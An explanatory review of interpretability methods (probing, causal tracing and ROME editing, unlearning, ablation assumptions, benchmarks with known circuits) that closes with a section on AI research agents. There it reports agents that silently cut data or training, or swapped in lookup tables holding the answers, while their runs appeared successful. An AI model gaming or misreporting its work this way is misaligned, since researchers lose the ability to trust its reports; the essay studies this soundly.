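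The paper's title suggests a broader conclusion than its data support. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use something along that direction. Judging features by their alignment with the probe, while ignoring how active they are, did not work. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by both alignment and activity, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. The removals also did not make the model more honest. In one test with 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

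They also found that the features a probe weights most heavily can depend on an arbitrary setting. They trained another probe, a logistic regression, with several strengths of regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights. Its accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most heavily weighted features changed. They measured the overlap with the top 30 features of the unpenalised probe as the number of shared features divided by the number in either list. Under the strongest penalty, this overlap fell to 0.07. When features are correlated, many sets of weights can classify equally well, so it makes little sense to look for a single set of features that the probe relies on.

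### Readable directions that don't steer the model

All of these experiments used fully trained models. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when during training a variable becomes readable and when it begins to affect behaviour. The study covers Pythia models of six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training.

Xun measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes reached at least 0.990 in every model after only 1,000 training steps. Xun then pushed the activity along the probe's direction and compared the effect on the model's answer with the effect of pushing along random directions:

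z = (effect of the probe's direction − average effect of random directions) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step, z was between −2 and 2, so the probe's direction did no better or worse than random ones. Four of the other five effects were negative, meaning that pushing towards the right answer made it less likely, and all four came in the first 2,000 steps. The fifth was positive, but it appeared only in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. Chance alone would put about two of the 48 values outside the range from −2 to 2, so a single positive result means very little.

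Xun's title says that representations become readable before they become causal. The evidence is much stronger for the first half, because the directions hardly ever became causal. The probe also read the variable almost perfectly after 1,000 steps, which suggests that the variable was nearly explicit in the prompt. If so, the probe may have been detecting the input rather than something the model had computed.

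The null results apply only to one direction, not to all the relevant information in the model. By the end of training, the largest model's own answer scores had an AUROC of 0.909, so something inside it must have carried the answer to the output, but pushing along the probe's direction had no measurable effect on that process. The size of the push may also matter. In the largest model, the typical activity along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of 1 was about 26 times the usual activity at the start and about half of it at the end. Very large pushes could have contributed to the early harmful effects, although Xun reports that where pushing had no effect, several strengths gave similar results. Results from two OLMo-2 models were consistent with these findings, but Xun rates that evidence as weak.

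### When it is enough that information is available

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a network uses the information that a probe reads. Shen and colleagues accept that ordinary probes can be indispensable for finding private data. In their experiments, a probe identified speakers from the activity of a speech model with 94.5% accuracy, averaged over speakers. If a company shared those activations believing they were anonymous, anyone able to train such a probe could identify the speakers, whether or not the model used their identity. Similarly, engineers who decode brain activity to move a cursor or an artificial limb only need the decoder to work.

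Selectivity matters less here too. Someone trying to identify speakers can use as powerful a probe as they like, so a privacy test should look for probes that memorise the link between voices and names. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because another probe might succeed. Information can be present even when a decoder misses it, as with the scans that didn't reveal the identity of faces.

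Xun makes a similar case for using probes to monitor AI systems, arguing that a probe can be a good sensor even if its direction is useless for steering. Xun is right that a monitor's direction doesn't need to have a causal effect, but a monitor also has to keep working in situations it wasn't trained on. Tiwari and colleagues cite a study in which highly accurate probes detected the format of a task instead of the intended kind of reasoning. Such a monitor could fail as soon as the format changed. Its designers could skip testing whether the model uses the information, but they would still need to test the probe on data where the concept and its usual correlates don't occur together.

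## Finding where a fact is stored and editing it there

A probe can find information that a language model never uses, so researchers who want to know where a model stores a fact have to intervene on its activity. One well-known way to do this, causal tracing, comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. For example, exercise might improve sleep partly by reducing stress. A researcher who could hold stress fixed while people exercised would learn how much of the benefit comes from reduced stress. In a language model, the cause is the text, the intermediate steps are the vectors inside the model, and the effect is the probability of the next word.

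### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded every vector. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually stopped the model from giving the correct answer. In the third they kept the noise but restored one vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. This method, called causal tracing, is a form of activation patching in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first.

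Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for a similar prompt, "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. They measure how much of this loss a restoration recovers:

tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (probability without noise − probability with noise)

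If restoring a layer's output raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.461/0.922 = 0.5. When researchers trace MLPs or attention separately, they usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, because a single layer contributes too little.

Meng and his co-authors traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from those vectors.

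Such a result doesn't by itself show that the layer with the largest effect stores the fact, or that this layer is the place to edit it, though people often conclude both. Models store facts in their weights, whereas tracing restores activity, which can carry information from earlier layers. Even if the layer does store the fact, a change somewhere else might override it. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

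### Writing a new fact into one layer

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tests its account of how facts are stored with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats an MLP's output matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k is the activity of the MLP's neurons, and the value Wk is the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Suppose a researcher wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME runs the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and averages the neurons' activity at the last token, which gives the key k\*. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. A penalty discourages values that would also change how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the weights:

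new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that describes which neurons tend to be active together in ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k\* gives exactly v\*. To see what happens to other facts, suppose that C is the identity matrix and k\* has length 1. Another key k′ then produces

new output = Wk′ + (k′·k\*)(v\* − Wk\*)

The edit doesn't change the output for a key at right angles to k\*, but a key with an overlap of 0.6 gets 60% of the change. An edit can therefore affect other subjects with similar keys.

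ROME worked well on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements for testing edits. After each edit, GPT-2 XL almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so on 96.4% of paraphrases. On similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on similar subjects. ROME's edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing effects were also large on average. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

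### Whether tracing predicts which edits work

Because agreement between averages can hide differences between facts, Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For many of these facts, the tracing effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method normally edit. Yet ROME's edits at layer 6, its default, were almost completely successful on average. If tracing showed where to edit, facts with larger tracing effects at layer 6 should have been easier to edit there. But the correlation between tracing effect and editing success at that layer was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero.

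They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (probability after − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

A rise from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, scores 0.75. Across ROME edits at nine layers, the edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in this score. Adding the tracing effect raised the explained share to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make tracing look slightly worse than it is, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and his co-authors also tried three other editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads ROME's change over several layers, and two kinds of fine-tuning that limit how much each weight can change. They applied all four methods to five tasks, some of which resemble causal tracing more closely than ordinary editing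 does.

| Task | What the edit should do | Most variance that tracing added with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Produce a chosen false answer | 0.2% |
| Tracing reversal | Produce the answer the model gave with noise | 1.5% |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer less likely | 0.3% |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1% |
| Fact forcing | Produce the true answer despite the noise | 3.2% |

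In some of these tests, the choice of layer left much of the variance unexplained. For fine-tuning one layer to amplify facts, for instance, it explained only 38.3%, and adding tracing results raised this to just 39.3%. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as tracing. The results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, with a form of ablation in place of tracing, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. This is strong evidence against using causal tracing to choose a layer for each fact, at least for short factual prompts in models of this size.

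These results about localization are evidence against the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where it is stored. They don't show that facts have no location, and they don't test Farah's locality assumption. Editing researchers also use "locality" in a third sense. In *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025), it is a score for how well an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. An edit could score well without being made where the original fact is stored.

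### What a successful edit shows

An edit can change a model's answer even when it is made in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Suppose four layers add 1, 4, 1 and 0 to the model's score for "Seattle", for a total of 6. Tracing would pick out the second layer, which adds the most. But an editor could change the answer to "Paris" by making any one of the four layers add 10 to the score for "Paris", even the fourth, which stores nothing about Seattle.

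Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this would be surprising, because reordering a transformer's layers can badly damage it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the residual stream. Meng's group, however, had cited a study that found that reordering the layers makes little difference.

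Causal tracing can be defended as answering a different question from editing. Tracing is meant to find where the model's activity carries a fact, while editing tests where a change to the weights would best alter the answer. Hase et al. take this view and still consider causal tracing a reasonable way to study the first question. But if the questions differ, a successful edit is not evidence of where the model's activity carries the fact. This is a problem for the many studies that identify a component, edit it, and treat the edit's success as confirmation.

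Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit confirms where a behaviour is stored. They developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location and applied it to a case where the evidence from editing had seemed strong. The best edits at randomly chosen locations could be as effective as training the whole model towards the desired behaviour. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about location unless the researcher also shows that equally optimized edits fail elsewhere.

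### Tests on newer models

Researchers still often organise this work around locating a component first. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) structures its survey of more than 200 papers around finding the components responsible for a behaviour and then manipulating them.

The traced layer can depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". The Space Needle's location moved from layer 18 to layer 14 after a smaller change in wording. These are only a few examples, and the last Eiffel Tower prompt could reasonably end with "Europe" instead of "Paris". Still, a method that edits a single layer needs the traced layer to vary less with wording.

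Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing and editing in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were ordinary language models, and two were diffusion models, which start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps. In all four, tracing identified the same early-to-middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, and edits there worked well. Tracing therefore seems useful for finding the general region and the right token.

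Tracing was less reliable for choosing exact layers. Across layers, the correlation between average tracing effect and average editing success was 0.98 in one diffusion model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream. Even the 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase's result, because it uses averages over many facts and doesn't show that tracing can pick the best layer for a particular fact. Park and Jo chose their editing layers by trying edits at different layers and measuring the results.

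The size of the tracing effect also poorly predicted how well editing would work. Among facts that the models were equally confident about, the largest effect in LLaDA, a diffusion model, was between 18% and 57% of the largest effect in LLaMA, its ordinary counterpart. Yet edits worked about equally well in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token. Edits with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models because of how these models fill in an answer, not because of where the edit was made.

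### Erasing a fact instead of overriding it

In the four-layer example, adding 10 to "Paris" changes the answer but leaves all the information about Seattle in place. That is a serious problem for unlearning, which aims to remove private or dangerous information so that nobody can recover it, though it hardly matters when correcting an outdated fact. Hase's fact-erasure task measured only the probability of the model's answer, so it couldn't show whether the information was still there.

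*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that location matters more for this purpose and that causal tracing measures the wrong thing. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the earlier MLP layers that add the fact to the model's representation of the subject. For a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes on each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly.

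The researchers then fine-tuned only the chosen components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Edits to the fact-lookup layers held up better when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, or retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Every localisation method had the same number of trainable parameters, so the advantage over tracing didn't come from changing more of the model. This is good evidence that some ways of locating facts are useful. The advantage was less clear when the researchers changed the sport of every athlete in a category, where most choices of location performed about equally.

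*Precise Localization of Memories* selects individual neurons instead of whole layers, and also reports better edits than methods based on causal tracing. But for the reason Wang and Veitch give, better edits alone don't show that those neurons store the facts. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that effective unlearning doesn't require changing one particular set of parameters. This counts against the idea that each fact has a unique set of weights that must change for the model to unlearn it.

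None of these studies has an independent record of where the model stores each fact, so checking one localisation method against another shows only whether the two agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *LACUNA* by planting facts in known weights. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups were to be forgotten and three retained.

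Each unlearning method was scored by AUROC on how well its changes picked out the weights that held the target facts. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely better than guessing, although the model's outputs suggested that it had forgotten the addresses almost completely. A simple method that was given the locations of the weights to change scored 0.915. After further training on other people's details, the model edited with this method also leaked the fewest of the supposedly forgotten addresses. For driver's licence and phone numbers, however, the method was no more resistant to this further training than the best existing method.

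The test is somewhat unfair to methods that choose whole layers. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted facts across nearly all the layers, so knowing the right layer couldn't help much. For one method, they also took the layers from earlier tracing research instead of running causal tracing on their own models. Their result shows that changing the right weights can make forgetting more durable, and that one can't tell from a model's answers whether a method changed those weights. It doesn't show how well causal tracing would find facts a model learned in the ordinary way.

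Knowing where a fact is stored may not be enough to edit it without damaging other knowledge that the same part of the model supports. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning algorithms the same and varied only the model. With all three algorithms, models whose representations overlapped less could forget the target information with less damage to their other knowledge. ROME's update formula shows one way overlap causes damage. The more another subject's key resembles the edited one, the more the edit changes the output for that other subject, even if the editor has chosen the right layer.

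## How the cases compare, and which checks can come first

Hase and colleagues had to edit hundreds of facts at several layers and compare the results to find out whether causal tracing shows where to edit a fact. Some of the other assumptions take much less work to check. For example, you can tell from a transformer's basic design, without running the model, that single coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning under that design. The table compares the seven cases.

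| Method | Assumption | What the tests found | Could researchers have known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions and tuning curves on a microprocessor | A part that stops one game, or follows brightness, exists for that purpose | False for the transistors that Jonas and Kording examined | Yes, but only from the chip's design, and nobody has such a design for a brain |
| Lesions in brains | Undamaged parts go on working as before | False in simulated networks and doubtful in animals | Partly: two-way connections make it unlikely, but only measurement shows how large the effect is |
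| Ablation in language models | Undamaged parts go on working as before | True of some later components and false of others | Partly: later layers can always respond, but the design doesn't reveal which ones will |
| Naming selective neurons in image networks | The network's own axes are special, and its output depends on its selective neurons | Both partly true, depending on the network and the neuron | Partly for the axes, from the design; no for the neurons' importance |
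| Tuning curves for coordinates of the residual stream | Single coordinates are the right units | Mostly false, though they are slightly more informative than random directions | Mostly, from the design |
| Probes | The network uses whatever a probe can read | False as a rule, true in some cases | Only where the wiring leaves the information no path to the output |
| Causal tracing before editing | The best place to edit a fact is where tracing finds it | False for choosing a layer for each fact, roughly true for the general region | No |

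### What each assumption takes to test

Questions about axes take the least work to answer, because part of the answer follows from the network's design. The design doesn't determine the effect of training, as the conflicting results from AlexNet and ConvNeXt show, so a researcher who wants to name a unit should still compare it with units on randomly rotated axes. This comparison needs no extra runs of the network, because the researcher can rotate activity already recorded.

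We can learn much less about modularity from the design, and testing parts one at a time isn't enough, since two parts that can replace each other both look unimportant. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016) that solved this problem. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of a motor region show which movement it will make. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. This test alone could not show whether that side had restored the plan by itself or the other side had helped. When they silenced both sides, the activity had still not recovered by the end of the wait, which suggests that each side can hold the plan and restore it in the other.

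To learn whether a network uses a piece of information, a researcher must change that information and as little else as possible. Ablating an attention head removes everything the head carries, whereas replacing its activity on "The keys" with its activity on "The key" mainly changes the grammatical number.

### How much violation a claim can survive

Few of these assumptions are simply true or false, so a check is useful only if the researcher decides beforehand how large a violation would matter. That depends on the claim. Suppose later components restore a fraction ρ of the effect that removing a head would otherwise have:

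measured drop = (1 − ρ) × full effect

If later components never add to the damage and ρ is at most 0.7, a measured drop of 0.5 means a full effect of between 0.5 and 0.5/0.3 = 1.67. Another head with a drop of 2 must then have the larger effect, so the researcher can still rank the two heads even though the locality assumption is badly wrong. If the first head's drop is 0.8 instead, its full effect could be as high as 2.67, and the researcher can't say which head matters more.

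How much self-repair is acceptable depends on the claim. Self-repair doesn't affect the claim that ablating a head lowers accuracy by 20 points on certain prompts. But if complete repair is possible, finding no drop in accuracy can't establish that a head does nothing, because the repair could have hidden an effect of any size.

Statisticians have found that a check can correctly detect a violated assumption and still lead to a worse choice of method. In *Should We Test the Model Assumptions Before Running a Model-based Test?*, Shamsudheen and Hennig (2023) simulated data from a strongly skewed distribution, which violates the assumption of the t test, a standard way to compare two averages, that data follow a bell curve. A common version of the t test missed a real difference in 33.9% of the simulations, while a rank test that doesn't assume a bell curve missed it in 48.5%. A procedure that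 checked the assumption first usually detected the violation and switched to the rank test, so it missed the difference just as often as the rank test did. Shamsudheen and Hennig conclude that a check should separate harmful violations from harmless ones, since no model's assumptions hold exactly.

### One imagined study and its costs

Suppose a researcher studies a model with 144 attention heads, using 200 pairs of sentence openings such as "The keys" and "The key". Ablating one head, H, often makes the model choose the wrong verb. The researcher wants to claim that H supplies the rest of the model with information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

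The claim requires that a head is a sensible unit, which the researcher can tell from the transformer's design without running the model. It also requires that the model uses the information about grammatical number in H's output. To test this, the researcher runs the model on each plural opening, replacing H's output with its output from the singular partner, which takes 200 runs. Another 200 runs, using H's output from a different plural opening such as "The cups", show whether any swap would do the same damage. By recording all the later components during these runs, the researcher can also test the locality assumption without further runs.

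Checking whether other heads do the same job takes much more computation, because n heads require n single ablations but n(n − 1)/2 pairwise ones. The table is based on 200 prompts and a computer that completes 100 runs per second.

| What the researcher ablates | Combinations | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head alone | 144 | 28,800 | 5 minutes |
| H together with each other head | 143 | 28,600 | 5 minutes |
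| Every pair of heads | 10,296 | 2,059,200 | 5.7 hours |
| Every group of three heads | 487,344 | 97,468,800 | 11 days |

Testing H with every other head takes so little compute that there is little reason to skip it. Testing every pair is also feasible for heads, but not for neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs, and testing them all on a single prompt would take 33 years at the same speed. Testing a random sample of pairs helps only if strong interactions are fairly common. If 1% of the pairs of heads interact strongly, a random sample of 300 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only one of the 10,296 pairs does, the chance is 3%.

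When a test fails, the researcher can often keep a narrower claim. If ablating H harms the model but the singular output doesn't change the verb, the researcher can report that the model depends on H for these prompts, but not that H supplies the number. If the output from "The cups" does as much damage as the singular output, the effect isn't specific to number. If removing H and another head together does far more damage than the two separate removals, and a meaningless change of the same size does not, H is probably one of several heads that share the job.

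### Principles instead of a checklist

Hu and colleagues propose a more general version of this reasoning. They start from the principle that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it. They then treat the choice between neurons, heads and larger groups as a hypothesis, distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and distinguish a component's effect from its role. The last two principles concern how those roles depend on one another and what stays the same across conditions, such as training from different random seeds.

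Hu and colleagues want researchers to apply the principles "recursively", not as a "static checklist", because an answer to one question can reopen an earlier one. In the imagined study, if the researcher found that H shares its job with other heads, they would have to study the group instead of the one head and repeat the swap for the group. Hu and colleagues cite a similar case with SAEs. Individual features can differ between SAEs trained from different seeds, while the subspaces they occupy stay much the same, so the subspace may be the better unit to study.

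A fixed first round of quick tests can still be useful, since the researcher can revise the claim and start again. But the principles include no limits on self-repair or overlap and no rule for when to stop, so researchers have to set both for each claim.

In an earlier paper, *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) are more specific about how demanding a test should be. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is one that would probably expose a false hypothesis. They want researchers to ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent.

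Suppose an ablation test gives a positive result in 90% of cases where the proposed mechanism exists and 60% of cases where it doesn't. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, a positive result raises the probability of the mechanism only from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If a control for general damage cuts the false positive rate from 60% to 10%, the same result raises the probability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 90%, so most of the ablation's value then comes from the control.

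Vilas et al. also argue that studying a network's smallest parts without a theory doesn't avoid assumptions, because researchers still choose which parts to study, what to change and which behaviours to watch, and each choice can be wrong. Stating the assumptions at least makes it possible to test them. Similarly, He et al. ask researchers to state whether each study's claim concerns behaviour, the algorithm or the physical parts.

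### Practising on networks with known mechanisms

To find out how severe a test is, Vilas and colleagues recommend trying the method on a system whose design is known. A tool called Tracr makes such systems by compiling a short program, such as one that sorts a list, directly into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows what each component does. But the compiled transformers look very unlike trained networks. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they contain no superposition.

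Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to carry out known programs. During training, they swapped a component's activity between two inputs, made the matching swap in the Tracr model, and penalised the new network if the outputs differed. They also swapped activity in components that had no counterpart in the program, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, those components affected the answer. *InterpBench* contains 86 models, including one for a simplified version of the name task. The program also gives each component's role, so *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses such models to grade explanations written by AI agents.

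The benchmark can separate methods that looked equally good before. ACDC, which searches for circuits by intervening on connections, clearly did better than Subnetwork Probing. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people found by hand, had not shown a significant difference between them.

Gupta and colleagues admit that good results on *InterpBench* may not carry over to large language models, because its models are very small and each has only one task. The results may also not carry over because the training discourages self-repair, by penalising a network when other components make up for a swap that should have changed the answer. An ablation method could do well on these models because the locality assumption holds there, and then fail on an ordinary language model where it doesn't.

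*InterpBench* argues more confidently that failure carries over, so that a method that can't find the right circuits in the benchmark's models won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. This is plausible but too strong. The benchmark's models have very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output. This could explain the poor results of Subnetwork Probing, which relies on gradients, and ordinary models may not have the same problem.

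Larger test networks trained on ordinary text would narrow the gap. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) offers 35 language models with known computational units in every layer, intended as a step between toy models and the large models that companies deploy. They avoid artificial tasks, but their designers deliberately made them interpretable, so a method may still work better on them than on an ordinary model.

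### Checks with assumptions of their own

One objection is that a check also rests on assumptions, and checking those would require further checks without end. The most direct evidence for this worry concerns faithfulness, the usual score for how well a circuit works when researchers ablate everything outside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a higher score identifies the better circuit.

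They made many circuits of equal size by replacing some connections in known circuits with others. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched those of the intact model. They then tested it on new prompts, in most tasks by counting how often it gave the intact model's answer. For the task of completing a range of years, they counted how often it gave a year later than the starting one. On that task, faithfulness scores calculated with zero ablation were higher for the worse of two altered circuits in 53.4% of pairs, which is no better than chance. In those pairs, the circuit with the higher score was 25.5 percentage points worse on average.

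Mean ablation reduced this error rate to 6.2%. In one *InterpBench* model, 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version were wrong with zero ablation, and none were with mean ablation. But mean ablation did worse than zero ablation on the name task, so neither is reliable in general.

Geng and colleagues think the replaced signals cause the errors, because the circuit's own components respond to the unusual inputs they receive. They restored some of the intact model's signals, which corrected 96 of 100 wrong rankings. They had selected these 100 cases, so the figure isn't a general success rate, but it is good evidence that the replacements contributed.

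Their measure has a weakness too, because they also tested performance on new prompts by replacing signals with ones from other inputs. When the faithfulness score used the same kind of replacement, the error rates in four ordinary language-model tasks were only 4.4% to 7.8%, and the average loss in performance was between 1 and 4 points. Some of these errors may just reflect the difference between the two measures, because a tiny change in probability can flip an answer. Errors were more common among circuits that four automated search methods found in those tasks, where the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

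Wrong rankings occurred in all ten *InterpBench* tasks and all four ordinary ones, so the weakness found in the benchmark's known networks was not limited to them. But the rates in *InterpBench* ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%, which makes it hard to predict the rate for a new model.

The objection shows that no check can give certainty, but checks can still be useful because two checks can have different weaknesses. If zero ablation, mean ablation and a swap with a partner sentence all point to the same head, a single faulty replacement can't explain the result. Checks that share an assumption give less protection. For example, Shamsudheen and Hennig note that if a study's observations aren't independent, both a t test and a preliminary test for normality may be invalid.

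### Needing the answer in order to check it

Another objection is that a good check requires the knowledge the method was supposed to provide. Jonas and Kording knew how their microprocessor worked, but someone without that knowledge would not have thought to make it repeat one instruction before damaging it. Similarly, the researcher in the imagined study could choose "The key" as the partner of "The keys" only after guessing that grammatical number was the relevant property.

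Some checks need no such guess, including reading the network's design, rotating saved activity, ablating pairs, and adding meaningless changes of the same size. For the others, researchers can often get the missing idea from other kinds of evidence. Vilas and colleagues give the example of speech. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood what those regions do much better once they had a theory of the steps involved. Likewise, a researcher can learn from a language model's answers alone that it matches verbs to subjects, then look inside the model for information about whether the subject is singular or plural. The objection is harder to answer when researchers explore a network without a hypothesis, because they don't know which information to change.

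### Choosing a method after a preliminary test

Statisticians also object that checking an assumption can distort the results of the main test. In *To test or not to test*, Rochon, Gondan and Kieser (2012) simulated thousands of studies in which two groups of 30 came from the same skewed distribution, so any difference the t test reported was a false alarm. Without a preliminary check, the t test gave false alarms in 4.7% of studies, close to the intended 5%. Among studies where both groups had passed a strict check for a bell curve, the rate was 17.0%. When the researchers instead pooled the two groups' deviations from their own averages and applied the check to those, the rate among studies that passed was 70.9%.

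The check caused this by selecting unusual samples. A skewed population rarely produces a sample that looks like a bell curve, and the few that look like one are unrepresentative in ways that mislead the t test. Shamsudheen and Hennig point out that selection changes the data even when the assumption is true, because the check rejects some good samples. But in the simulations where the population did follow a bell curve, this had almost no effect on the t test.

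The full procedure did much better than these figures suggest. Whenever the check failed, Rochon and colleagues used a rank test instead, and the overall rate of false alarms stayed close to 5%:

overall error = (chance of passing × error after passing) + (chance of failing × error after failing)

If one skewed dataset in 1,000 passes, an error rate of 70.9% among those that pass adds only 0.07 percentage points to the overall error rate. Rochon and colleagues say the high error rates would apply to researchers who kept collecting samples until one passed, but consider this practice unlikely in medicine.

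This is much easier to do by accident in interpretability. Suppose a researcher screens 144 heads for self-repair on 20 prompts and studies only the heads that show none. Self-repair varies between prompts, so some heads will pass by chance, and their effects will look cleaner on those 20 prompts than on others. Measuring the effects on new prompts avoids this problem. Shamsudheen and Hennig recommend independent data for the same reason where it is available, but splitting a small dataset leaves less for the main test. That matters less for a language model because new prompts are usually easy to produce. New prompts don't help if the researcher tries many heads, layers and kinds of ablation and reports only the combination that passed. In that case, the researcher needs to fix the rule for choosing a method before seeing the results and report how many candidates failed.

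## Whether AI research agents can check the assumptions

Most of the checks described so far are short programs, but someone has to choose them, run them and interpret the results. Researchers have begun to give this kind of work to AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next.

How much an agent can help depends on how much of the thinking it has to do. Suppose a researcher believes that attention head H supplies the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The researcher could tell an agent to replace H's output with the output H produces on "The cups" and report the change, and the agent would only have to run that check correctly. If the researcher gave the agent only the claim about H, the agent would also have to choose the swap. The task is harder still if nobody has asked whether a single head is the right unit, because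 the agent would have to notice that the claim depends on that assumption. Most of the evidence is about running and choosing checks, and hardly anyone has tested whether agents notice unstated assumptions.

### Running checks from a list

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had AI agents review 30 pieces of interpretability research. AI agents produced 20 of these (ten replications of published work and ten answers to open questions), and people wrote the other ten. The reviewing agents ran on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and worked through a pass-or-fail checklist that included whether the code runs, whether the effects are statistically significant and whether the findings hold for a new model.

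Human experts used the same checklist, and the agents agreed with them on more than 80% of the judgements. The agents found 67 of the experts' 87 failures and reported 51 others. If all 51 are real, the agents found 86% of the 138 failures and the experts found 63%. If none are real, 43% of the failures the agents reported were false. The experts rated the agents' reports above 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that most of the reported failures were real. But the three experts also co-wrote the paper, and each piece of research had only one expert assessor. The scoring also favoured finding faults, because an item counted as failed if any of three runs failed it.

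Agreement dropped to about 45% on average when the agents couldn't see the code or couldn't run it. In one replication, a circuit's reported score was 0.66, but rerunning the analysis gave 0.72. The original agent had calculated the score on only some of the examples, which a reader of its report could not have known.

An agent can also change a check while appearing to run it. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 30 long runs in which agents tried to reproduce machine-learning papers. Some agents silently used less data or less training, or replaced a failed component with a lookup table that already contained the answers. The programs still finished without errors. An agent told to use mean ablation on 200 prompts could similarly run out of memory and switch to 20 prompts, or to zero ablation, which doesn't require computing an average.

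Yu and his co-authors try to prevent this by writing the required data, components and measures into a file before the run and comparing the finished code with it. For example, if a program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them. They report that 93% of runs executed robustly with this system. By their own argument, successful execution isn't evidence that an experiment was faithful, so this figure doesn't show how well the constraints work. Still, writing down the requirements beforehand is a sensible precaution, and it takes little effort when the researcher already knows which check to run.

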